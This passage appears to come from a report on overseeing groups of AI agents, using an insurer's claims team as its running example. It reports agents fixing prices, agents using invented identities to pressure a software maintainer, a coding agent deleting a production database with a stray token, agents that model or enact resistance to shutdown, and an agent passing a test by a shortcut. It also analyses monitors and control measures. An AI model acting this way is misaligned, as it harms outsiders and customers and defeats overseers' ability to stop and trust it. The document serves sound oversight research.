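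Harmful choices fell from 55% to 5.0%, as intended, but the share of problems solved fell from 29.0% to 14.3%. Always taking the minimal solution would have solved 12.0%, so the agent's extra effort achieved little. The method also needs feedback after each choice on whether that choice did harm. Overman and Bayati say it is poorly suited to rare catastrophes. It controls one agent at a time and does not divide blame among agents in a group.

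### When agents act alike

In several experiments from Anthropic's August 2026 study, the trouble came from the agents' combined behavior rather than from any one agent. In the job-queue experiment, the agents had no other way to coordinate, and they wrote programs that tried to submit their jobs 30 times a second. Each program made sense for the agent that wrote it, because waiting would have let others go first. But together, one run's agents made 2.4 million requests and got 117 jobs accepted, or about one success per 20,500 requests. Two such programs would have been enough to fill the weather service's capacity.

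Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules for sharing a system. Its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates. A fixed allowance for each agent would be more dependable where one organisation controls the queue.

In the pricing experiment, agents achieved their goal at buyers' expense. Anthropic's seller agents were told to maximise their own profits, and they fixed prices, whereas economists expect sellers with identical goods and costs to undercut one another until the price is close to cost. A supervisor who looked at profits would have seen a success. The harm would show only in the prices buyers paid, and buyers have no trace to inspect. Blocking messages between the agents did not help, so an organisation that uses pricing agents has to watch the prices themselves.

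Agents can also make the same choice without trying to match anyone. Besides the 18 of 30 agents that picked the same name for their copies of a program, agents in several runs of a writing workshop titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another experiment, Anthropic asked a group to build something impressive, and over half the agents chose one of two kinds of program. They ran into similar problems even though they could have warned one another. In a repeated game that rewarded cooperation, all the agents betrayed one another at the same moment, which lowered their own rewards.

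Suppose the insurer's 200 agents each recommend one of ten roofers to a customer. If their choices were spread evenly, each firm would get about 20 customers. If 60% of the agents recommend the same firm, as with the 18 out of 30, that firm gets 120 customers and some of them wait months for a roof.

The same tendency leads to correlated failure, in which many agents make the same mistake at once, as when copies of one model all cheat on the same day. If each of n agents makes a mistake with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' mistakes, the typical spread (the standard deviation) of the number of mistakes is

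√(n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ])

If 200 agents each have a 2% error rate, they make four mistakes on average, whether or not their errors are correlated. The standard deviation is about 2 if the agents err independently and about 20 if the correlation between their errors is 0.5. An outsider who could handle four wrong emails a day may be unable to cope with 60 at once.

Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on different models. But Anderson warns that one feature of a shared environment could lead many agents astray together, even if they never exchange a message. At the insurer, a wrong note about storm cover in the claims database could mislead every copy that reads it. Running some copies on another company's model would help with errors caused by the model's quirks, but not with errors caused by the note.

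### Harm to an outside maintainer

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered a more serious case in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI gave agents with internet access a hard cybersecurity exercise and ran it 122 times across seven models. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

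In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the project's human maintainer to accept it. The maintainer, who had no part in the test, had to check the code and refused it. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but admits that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

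These actions were attempts to complete the exercise, so they are less accidental than the flood of weather queries. As in the Hugging Face incident, the agents were under unusual conditions. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and the instructions in some runs wrongly implied that the agent could succeed only by going beyond the exercise. But some agents behaved this way even with correct instructions. AISI cannot yet say how far the agents believed the situation was fictional.

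Nobody at AISI was watching for harm to outsiders. General security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the detection, and later worked with GitHub, the site hosting the project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the people they had contacted. AISI is now restricting internet access in these exercises, adding live monitoring and checking that tasks can be solved as intended.

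### A search procedure for the claims team

The manager should begin by listing who could be affected, starting from the agents' tools and asking who is at the other end of each one. The list has to include services the agents only read from. For each entry, the manager needs something to measure and a limit that applies to the whole group:

| Who could be affected | What to measure | Limit for the whole group |
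|---|---|---|
| The weather service and its other users | Slow and failed queries | 40 queries a second |
| Roofers | Emails per firm per day | One combined email per firm per day |
| Policyholders who have no claim | Waiting time on the telephone line | No new bulk letters while the wait exceeds ten minutes |
| Colleagues who use the same records | Changes outside the current claim | None without the records team's approval |

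The next step is to record these measures for several weeks before the agents start. Otherwise nobody will know whether a ten-minute phone wait is unusual. If the agents are already running, the manager could ask the roofers and the weather service for their earlier figures.

Software has to enforce the limits in one place. Dividing 40 queries a second among 200 agents works until somebody starts another 50 agents, so each agent should have to draw on a shared allowance before it sends a query. The insurer can do this only for its own agents. If three insurers each kept to 40, the weather service would still receive 120 queries a second. Reid and colleagues say that no single organisation can control failures of this kind, so the weather service would have to set limits itself or the insurers would have to agree on them.

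The insurer should also release the agents in stages. Suppose it did not know the weather service's capacity and started with 20 agents, each sending a query every two seconds. Other users send 20 queries a second, so the total would be 30 a second and nothing would seem wrong. At 80 agents the total would reach 60, and replies would start to slow. The insurer would see this warning if it doubled the number of agents at each stage, but not if it went straight from 20 to 200, which would overload the service. Each stage should last long enough to include a busy day.

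Comparing the figures before and after the release has the same weakness as using the starting state as a baseline, because storms and holidays also affect the figures. The insurer therefore needs a control, such as a region where people still handle the claims. Suppose roofers' average response time rises from two days to five where the agents work, and from two to four in a similar region without them. Then the agents probably account for one of the three extra days.

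A control region does not help if both regions use the same weather service, since the overload would slow queries in both. In that case, the insurer could run the agents at full speed on randomly chosen days and at quarter speed on the others, then ask the service how many queries failed each day.

Some damage will affect people or things that nobody put on the list, so outsiders need a way to complain. Every email from an agent should name the insurer, say that an AI agent wrote it, and give an address that a person reads. The weather queries should carry the same contact details so that the farmers know whom to ask. The agents should not be able to answer or close these complaints.

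Few people will bother to write. If one affected roofer in 20 complains, three complaints suggest about 60 are affected. The manager could also call five outsiders a month, including some who have never complained, and ask what has changed for them. At ten minutes each, the calls would take less than an hour.

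## Pausing, correcting and shutting down the group

Suppose the insurer changes its agents' shared instructions at 9 a.m. By 10:30 the average small payment has risen by 200 dollars. The claims manager cannot yet tell whether the agents are overpaying or a hailstorm has produced more expensive claims. About 66 payments are in the two-hour hold, and the first will go out at 11. The manager can respond in several ways, from correcting one agent to restoring yesterday's database, but most work only if the insurer has prepared for them.

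### Six interventions in order of force

| Intervention | What the insurer must prepare | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect one agent | A record of which agents used its work | Other agents still relying on its earlier mistakes |
| Change the shared instructions | A version number on the instructions and on every claim | Claims that agents assessed partly under each version |
| Revoke permissions | A separate login for each agent and each system | Approved claims that nobody can pay |
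| Pause the group | A control outside the agents, and staff for urgent claims | Half-edited records and promises to customers that are running late |
| Shut the group down | A list of every running agent, including subagents | Unfinished claims whose reasoning exists only in the traces |
| Restore an earlier state | Separate backups and a log of every outside action | Emails and payments that no longer match the records |

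The manager need not try these in order. Revoking a permission is often the best first step in an emergency, because it can stop the harmful action without stopping everything else. Here, the manager could withdraw the payments agent's access to the bank while the other agents continue to read and assess claims. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes revocation, which ends an agent's active session, from de-provisioning, which permanently removes its identity and permissions. If the manager only ends the session, the agent may be able to log in again.

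A pause can take effect at once or after each agent finishes its current step. Stopping at once is safer if the current step is the harmful one, but it may leave a record half changed. Either way, the agents stop at different points in the work. For example, the payments agent may have told a customer to expect money tomorrow, while the assessment agent has just found a reason to pay less. Before restarting the agents, somebody has to check which claims changed during the pause.

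The agents must not be able to block any of these controls. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that instructions and training cannot reliably make an agent stop, so stopping it has to depend on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or get around. The paper also describes an agent that obeyed a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. On his instructions, the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. The insurer should therefore put the stop button in the software that runs the agents, and make that software check who is pressing it.

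Software can't always fully restore an earlier state. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the agent's changes to the outside world, only some of which it can undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories over long periods, calls rollback the rarest capability in the systems it covers. The ability to undo an outside action, such as a payment, is the rarest of all.

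A restored agent may also repeat earlier actions. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), it may word a repeated request slightly differently, so the receiving system treats it as new. If the insurer restored its database to 9 a.m., the payments agent could repeat a payment made after that time. To prevent this, the payment software could give each settlement a fixed reference and refuse to pay the same reference twice. The record of used references has to stay outside the restored database so that the restore doesn't erase it.

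The manager also has to choose the right state to restore. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a technically perfect snapshot can still contain a rejected document or a plan based on outdated assumptions. Restoring a snapshot from 10 a.m. would bring back the instructions that caused the trouble.

### The off-switch game

An agent is corrigible if it is willing to let the people in charge correct it or switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a rational agent would have a reason to be corrigible. Their agent wants what the human wants but is unsure what that is. It can take an action without permission, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the agent off.

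Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −12. Switching off is worth 0. If the agent acts without permission, the average result is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2

If the agent waits for a human who knows which case applies, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The agent therefore prefers to wait, and values the human's ability to switch it off at 4.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out to be good or bad.

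The result changes when the human makes mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 6 − 10.8e, which falls below 1.2 once e exceeds about 44%. An agent that is 95% sure the action is good has much less to gain from asking, and would stop deferring to a human who is wrong more than about 6% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer its passenger an off switch.

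A supervisor who approves requests without reading them also gives the agent no reason to wait. If the manager approves 93% of requests at random, waiting is worth 0.93 × 1.2, or about 1.12, which is less than the 1.2 the agent expects from acting without permission. The agent learns nothing from a random approval, and a random refusal occasionally blocks a worthwhile action.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mostly modelled the agent's uncertainty as a bell curve and assumed that humans make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic and works out the agent's choice for any pattern of beliefs and human errors. A larger problem with applying the model to current agents is that nobody has shown that a language model weighs its choices this way, and developers do not know how to give one a precise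 amount of uncertainty about what people want. So the game is better evidence about what makes deference reasonable than about what the claims agents will do.

### Agents that resist together

In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) extended the off-switch game to several agents. They found that an agent that would defer to a human when alone may stop deferring when it has to take other agents into account.

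In the main model, two agents simultaneously choose whether to act, wait or switch off. The agents and the human all receive the same payoff, but the agents may disagree about what it will be, and each knows what the other believes. The human knows the true value of every option but sometimes chooses badly. An agent is individually corrigible if it would wait when the other agent is off. An outcome is a Nash equilibrium if neither agent can do better by changing only its own choice. The group is corrigible if both agents waiting is a Nash equilibrium and no Nash equilibrium gives either agent a reason to prefer something else.

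In one example, each agent controls an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either one. An agent can launch its campaign in defiance of the manager, ask for approval and wait, or scrap the campaign. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of a shared budget and the second gets 60%, so the joint payoff is 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, each with a standard deviation of 1. The manager is quite error-prone and would approve a lone campaign worth 1 only 73% of the time.

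The table gives the payoffs the agents expect, with agent 1's first:

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 scraps** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 scraps its campaign, agent 1 prefers waiting (0.49) to launching (0.48). Agent 2 has the same preference if agent 1 scraps its campaign, so both are individually corrigible.

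Now suppose both agents are waiting. Agent 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Once it does, agent 2 expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. Agent 1 then expects −0.10, but would expect −0.18 if it went back to waiting. Both launching is the only stable outcome, although both agents would expect more if both waited. An agent that waits risks the manager running only the other campaign, and launching prevents that.

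The general condition depends on what an agent's action adds to the other's. For beliefs that follow a bell curve, an agent waits if

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

where μ is the average value it expects its action to add, σ² is the variance of that value, and β measures how error-prone the human is. In the example β is 1. Alone, agent 1 has a μ of 0.48 and a limit of 0.5, so it only just waits. If the second campaign is already running, launching the first adds 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns' values. The average is now 0.384 and the variance 0.32, which lowers the limit to 0.16, so agent 1 launches.

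The problem disappears when the value of both actions is the sum of their separate values, because what one agent adds is then the same whatever the other does. Agrawal and colleagues proved that, under this condition, individually corrigible agents remain corrigible as a group of any size. A small departure from it can break the result. For example, if an agent expects its action to add 0.4, and doing both actions brings a fixed bonus of 0.15, the total of 0.55 exceeds the limit of 0.5. Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure with several other ways of combining payoffs.

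Agents can fail to wait for human approval because they expect others to act, even when everyone would do best by waiting. An earlier version of the paper gives an example in which two countries' AI systems respond to a cyber threat. Each gets a payoff of 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act. An agent that waits while the other acts gets only 2, so each will act if it expects the other to. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, similarly point out that agents with the same goal as the human can come into conflict if they disagree about what the human prefers.

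The models leave out much of what happens in a real group. Agrawal and colleagues assume one human, simultaneous choices, fixed beliefs and no communication. Messages might help agents agree to wait, but in the Hugging Face incident they helped persuade hesitant agents to continue. The advertising example also depends on the manager making mistakes, because neither agent could gain by bypassing a manager who always chose correctly. Researchers have seen single language-model agents resist shutdown to finish a task, but this model does not show how often groups would do so.

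Its most useful lesson for the insurer is that giving each campaign its own budget would make the payoffs additive, so both agents would wait. A simpler remedy, which doesn't depend on the agents' preferences, is to remove the option of acting without permission, as the software limit on large payments does.

### When to step in

Intervening too early can also do harm. *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) uses "neglect benevolence" for the benefit of leaving a robot swarm alone for a while after a command. Neglect time in the fan-out formula instead assumes that performance gets worse while nobody is paying attention.

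They had 21 people each steer 40 simulated robots towards hidden targets. When the operator chose a direction, every robot misjudged it slightly, then corrected its course by averaging with its neighbours. A new command brought the errors back. Because six robots had to detect a target at the same time, a scattered swarm could miss targets. Each person worked under three conditions:

| Condition | Commands | Connectedness of the swarm | Targets found, out of 40 |
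|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
| 10-second delay each way | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Same delay, with a display predicting the robots' positions | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

The delay made operators wait, and the swarm held together better, but they found fewer targets. With the predictive display, operators still gave few commands and found nearly as many targets as without any delay. Seeing where the swarm was heading seems to have helped more than waiting alone.

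In *Neglect Benevolence in human control of robotic swarms*, Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) proved that the effect exists for one class of mathematical systems and gave a method for calculating the best moment to intervene. They noted that people have limited ability to judge that moment. In an experiment reported in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) found that people could learn to intervene near the best moment, and that showing them how close the robots were to agreement could help.

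Claims agents do not average their directions, so these results apply to them only loosely. But a group of agents also needs time to work through a change. At 10:30, some claims in the queue began under the old instructions and others under the new ones. If the manager rewrites the instructions again, three versions will be in use and the cause of the higher payments will be harder to find. A dashboard that separated the claims by version would show whether payments had risen only on claims begun under the newer instructions.

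Waiting is dangerous when errors can spread, so the decision should depend on whether the insurer can undo what happens during the wait. Because of the two-hour hold, no doubtful payment has left yet. The manager can check five of them before 11, at six minutes each. If the answer is still unclear, the manager can extend the hold and let the agents continue, which delays customers a little longer but loses no money.

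Without the hold, the 66 payments would already have gone out, and the insurer would have lost about 13,200 dollars if the increase was a mistake. Waiting another half-hour would add 22 payments and 4,400 dollars to the possible loss. Even if the manager put the chance of a mistake at only 20%, waiting would cost an average of 880 dollars, while blocking payments would delay 22 customers by half an hour. The manager should block the payments first and investigate afterwards. The other agents can keep working, because the insurer can correct their assessments later.

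### The PocketOS deletion

Some actions finish before anyone can decide whether to stop them. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car-rental businesses. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, was at his computer when it happened. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, reports that the incident took nine seconds and that Crane learned something was wrong when people texted him about systems going down.

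The agent had been doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate test copy of the system. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that it found a login that did not match and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It used a token, a digital key, from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also gave full control over the company's account with Railway, its hosting provider. The volume turned out to hold the live data. Railway stored the ordinary backups on the same volume, so they were lost too.

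PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy of its data. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms that no longer had records of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

Railway recovered the deleted data. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that it keeps disaster backups at another site, even for customers who have not set up their own. Customers already had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through Railway's website, but the older programming interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to that interface.

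Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token could have been restricted. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be, while Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but the set-up process did not make the choice obvious. Either way, a token that could change only web addresses would have prevented the deletion, and the 48-hour delay would have made it easy to reverse. Reacting faster would not have done either. The agent's written rules already forbade destructive actions that the user had not requested, so more instructions would have been a poor substitute for a narrower token.

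Only one agent was involved. In a group, it could have passed the token to others, as happened with the login credentials in the Hugging Face incident. The insurer should search for stray tokens in all the files its agents can read, and keep its backups under an account that none of the agents can use.

### Agents that act across many systems

All these measures are easier to apply inside one company's systems. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) discusses the legal scholar Noam Kolt's objection that stopping an agent may cause large economic losses, that the agent may resist, and that somebody may have to stop each of its subagents separately. An agent that has written to customers, instructed a bank and booked a roofer has also left effects in places its owner does not control. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that regulators, too, lack suitable tools for intervening in agents' actions.

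The paper replies that an organisation can withdraw an agent's authority without the agent's cooperation. If every subagent's credentials derive from the orchestrator's, revoking the orchestrator's credentials invalidates them all. This is a good answer for agents that use only the access they were given, provided every outside service checks whether a credential is still valid. Revoking the orchestrator's credentials would not have invalidated the token that the PocketOS agent found in a file. Revocation also does not solve the economic problem, so the insurer still needs people who can take over urgent claims.

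One of the two main replies about rollback is to delay outside actions until somebody or something has checked them. *Cordon* (2026) describes software that holds an agent's outgoing actions and examines the whole sequence before releasing them. This could catch a payment that looks reasonable on its own but relies on a summary the agent should not have trusted. Delaying actions works less well when the agent needs something from outside, such as a photograph from a customer, before it can continue.

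The other is to prepare an opposite action for each action the agents can take. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) logs an agent's actions and, if the task fails, reverses them starting with the most recent. If the agents had booked a roofer, emailed the customer and sent a payment, the software would ask for the money back, email a correction and cancel the roofer. The order comes from the log, so recovery does not depend on the agent's own account of what it did.

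But the bank may be unable to return the money, and the customer may already have turned down another roofer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares several systems of both kinds and finds that none removes the need to sort out effects that have already reached outside services. The objection is therefore stronger against rollback than against stopping. Before the insurer gives its agents access to another outside system, it should find out which actions that system can reverse, how long it allows for a reversal, and whom to call if the automatic reversal fails.

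## Testing whether the supervision works

The claims manager now has approval screens, a two-hour hold and a stop button. An auditor could tick off all three without learning whether the manager ever catches a mistake. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts such checklists with empirical tests, in which supervisors monitor a system for a set time and someone counts the errors they detect and correct. Checklists take little effort, but an auditor who relies on them can approve supervision that does not work. Tests need time and expertise, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another.

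The insurer needs both a checklist and a test. A checklist will reveal that a stop button is missing, but only a test can show whether the manager would press one in time. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge supervision by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and the insurer should use the same standard.

### Right answers from the wrong method

Checking finished work is the most common way to supervise AI, but it can miss serious faults. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* (Data & Society, July 2026) describes their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where scientists test whether coding agents can do ordinary research tasks in a way that other scientists would accept. A goal-plan-execution gap, in which an agent's plan departs from the goal or its actions depart from the plan, can occur without spoiling the result.

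In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the agent passed. The scientists found the shortcut only when they examined the agent's work.

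The laboratory's lead researcher also described an error that can be hard to notice. Agents had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was moving. Python counts from zero, while MATLAB counts from one. If an agent passes data between them without adjusting for this, it attaches every label to the wrong video frame. The code still runs without an error message, and the graph looks plausible.

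The claims team could make the same kind of mistake. If the assessment agent copied the amount from the last burst-pipe claim instead of reading the quote, the amount would sometimes be right by luck. A manager who checked only the amount would then approve the faulty method along with the correct result.

Passi and Singh divide supervision into three practices. Steering takes place before the agent starts, monitoring while it works, and auditing afterwards. Each has a weakness that shows up in the laboratory:

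- **Steering.** The scientists could have told the agent to average each fly separately. But nobody can list every step in advance, and a very detailed prompt does much of the agent's thinking for it.
- **Monitoring.** The lead researcher looks at a graph of the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they do not, something has already gone wrong. A shift of one frame would barely change the graph.
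- **Auditing.** This exposed the substitute fly, but it is slow. In another study that Passi and Singh cite, five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Their log ran to 7,230 words.

All three practices require the supervisor to know what the system can do, observe what it is doing, control its behaviour, and intervene in time. For example, the claims manager has to know that agents sometimes confuse floods with burst pipes, see the plumber's report, be able to hold the payment, and do so within two hours. Passi and Singh find that the companies building agents put most effort into intervention, because a confirmation prompt is easier to design than a usable account of an agent's work. Their cases show how faults can go unnoticed, but not how often faults occur.

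### Measuring a reviewer

Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to how much they miss. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

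In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the automatic checks, but many only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to review its own work. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed this at once, because the balance should have been zero. Skilled programmers fixed more defects than beginners, but people with more experience of AI agents did no better than others. The insurer should therefore prioritize knowledge of claims over experience with chatbots when choosing a supervisor.

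A better display may not help either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a new interface for reviewing an agent's work and tested it on 12 people. The participants found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident than before when they missed an error.

To judge a reviewer, somebody has to know which items are wrong. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose judging reviewers with signal detection theory. It separates sensitivity (how well a person can tell faulty items from sound ones) from response bias (how readily the person reports a fault).

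Suppose the insurer plants 100 faults among 2,000 items. The manager catches 60 of them and also flags 190 of the 1,900 sound items. The hit rate is 60% and the false-alarm rate is 10%. Sensitivity, written d′, is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 0.25 − (−1.28) ≈ 1.5

where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A reviewer who guesses scores 0. The usual measure of response bias is

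c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] = −½ × (0.25 − 1.28) ≈ 0.5

A positive bias value means the reviewer is reluctant to flag. A second reviewer who caught 78% of faults and wrongly flagged 22% of sound items would have the same sensitivity but no bias. Telling the manager to be stricter would mainly change the bias. To raise sensitivity, the insurer would have to provide better information, more time or more training.

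Real faults are much rarer than planted ones, so a smaller share of flags will be right in real work than in the test. In the test, 60 of the manager's 250 flags were right, or 24%. If one real item in 200 is faulty, 2,000 items contain 10 faults. With the same skill, the manager would catch 6 of them and also flag 199 sound items, so only 6 of 205 flags, or about 3%, would be right. A manager whose flags are wrong 97% of the time may stop raising them, and colleagues may start ignoring them.

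### Adding a second check

A second check can catch more faults or remove false alarms, depending on how the insurer combines the two reviewers' results. The first three rows below assume that both reviewers have the manager's hit rate and false-alarm rate, and that their mistakes are independent. The last row assumes that the second reviewer sees only the flagged items but has the original documents, recognises 90% of the faults among them, and wrongly confirms 5% of the sound items.

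| Arrangement, for 2,000 real items | Faults caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 6 | 199 | 3% |
| Act if either reviewer flags | 8.4 | 378 | 2% |
| Act only if both flag | 3.6 | 20 | 15% |
| Better-informed second check of flagged items | 5.4 | 10 | 35% |

The last arrangement loses few faults and removes 95% of the false alarms. If the manager reviews 40 items a day, the second reviewer would receive about four flags a day. The arrangement cannot recover the four faults that the manager never flagged, so the second reviewer would also need to read a sample of the unflagged items.

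All of these gains shrink if the two reviewers miss the same things. If each reviewer misses 40% of faults and their mistakes are independent, they both miss 16% of faults. If the second misses 80% of the faults that the first missed, they both miss 32%. Two copies of one model are likely to miss the same faults, and so are different models that read the same faulty summary. Dissanayake and colleagues point out that asking an agent to check its own code can look like verification without providing an independent judgement.

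Two people's checks may not be independent either. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers and found a risk of diffusion of responsibility, as in the teams of coding agents. The insurer can use its planted faults to measure how often two reviewers miss the same ones. If each reviewer misses 40 out of 100 and their misses are independent, both should miss about 16 of the same faults. If both miss 32, the second reviewer catches only 8 of the 40 faults the first missed, instead of about 24.

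### Five tests of the whole arrangement

Signal detection measures how well somebody reviews items one at a time. A supervisor of a group also has to stop agents, notice trouble in time and leave the organisation better off. The insurer could use five tests, which differ in how far anyone has tried them on language-model agents:

| Test | What it measures | Experience with language-model agents |
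|---|---|---|
| Planted faults | Whether the supervisor notices a known error | Tried on people reviewing one agent; in groups, mostly a test of the agents |
| Shutdown drill | Whether the supervisor can stop everything safely | Borrowed from process control |
| Timing | How long a fault lasts before somebody notices and stops it | Reconstructed after real incidents |
| Comparison with and without a supervisor | Whether supervision reduces harm | Tried with AI supervisors |
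| Near-miss review | Which check prevented the harm, and whether it was luck | Borrowed from aviation; one laboratory audit comes close |

**Planted faults.** Engineers have long broken parts of a system on purpose to see whether the rest keeps working. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) applies this method to groups of language-model agents by corrupting their communication and comparing the results with matched runs. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can target a particular agent, phase or message channel and marks the planted fault in the trace. An insurer could use the same methods to test the manager, provided that the manager cannot see the mark.

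Planted faults should enter where real ones do, such as in the handoff between the intake agent and the assessment agent, and the manager must be able to discover them. *SSCBench* (2026), which tests how agents respond to planted faults, accepts a case only if the agent could have discovered the fault before relying on it. Similarly, a misread repair quote tests the manager's attention only if the manager can open the original quote. Otherwise, a missed error reflects what the screen leaves out. The payment software must recognise every planted claim and block its payment.

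At two planted faults a day, the insurer would need ten weeks to reach 100. With 100 faults, a measured hit rate of 60% would mean a true rate of roughly 50% to 70%. With only 20, the range would be about 40% to 80%, which is too wide to compare two managers or two screens.

Frequent tests may overstate how well the manager usually catches faults. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But a manager who encounters a fault every 20 items is probably more alert than one who encounters a fault every 200. Once the insurer has a first estimate, it should plant faults less often and at irregular intervals.

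The manager should know that the tests happen, but not when. If the insurer punishes every miss, the manager can protect themselves by flagging nearly everything, which raises the hit rate without making them better at finding faults.

Power-plant operators rehearse emergencies in simulators, and the claims manager could rehearse a shutdown on a copy of the claims system. At an unannounced time, somebody reports that the payments agent is paying the wrong people. The insurer then records when the last agent stopped, whether any subagent kept running, how many payments got through, and whether staff could take over the urgent claims. Some drills should take place while the manager is on holiday, because the deputy may lack the right password. There seem to be no published results from such drills with groups of language-model agents.

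**Timing.** *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists detection delay among the useful measures of how agents fail. The insurer should separately record how long a fault takes to trigger an alarm, how long a person takes to notice it, and how long that person then takes to stop the agents. When the AI Security Institute's test agents acted against outsiders, detection took three days and stopping every run took less than an hour, so a faster stop button would have saved less than an hour. A planted fault gives an exact starting time, which is often missing after a real incident.

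**Comparing outcomes.** *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), a report on a 2025 research seminar, suggests comparing an AI system's performance with and without oversight. The comparison has to include the harm that supervisors do. Suppose independent assessors examine 200 old claims and find that the agents' proposals were wrong in 12. The manager, who has not seen the assessors' answers, corrects 7 of these but changes 3 correct proposals to wrong ones. Errors fall from 12 to 8, a net reduction of 4, which the insurer can weigh against the hours the manager spent. Using old claims also avoids leaving large real payments unsupervised for an experiment.

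*ReplayRCA* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for AI supervisors. It replays agents' runs to estimate how much damage an interruption would have prevented, then subtracts a penalty for interrupting. The two best of five supervisors prevented a net 29.1 and 27.5 points of damage, too close to tell which was better. All the failed runs came from three weaker agents, so a supervisor might have done well by recognising their style without reading the work. To check for this, the paper ranked the supervisors again without the strongest agent's runs, and the order stayed the same. An insurer should likewise make sure that its planted claims don't share a format that gives them away.

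Two groups of agents with similar accuracy can need very different amounts of supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. An insurer that compared only the systems' accuracy would miss that one needs about a third more review than the other.

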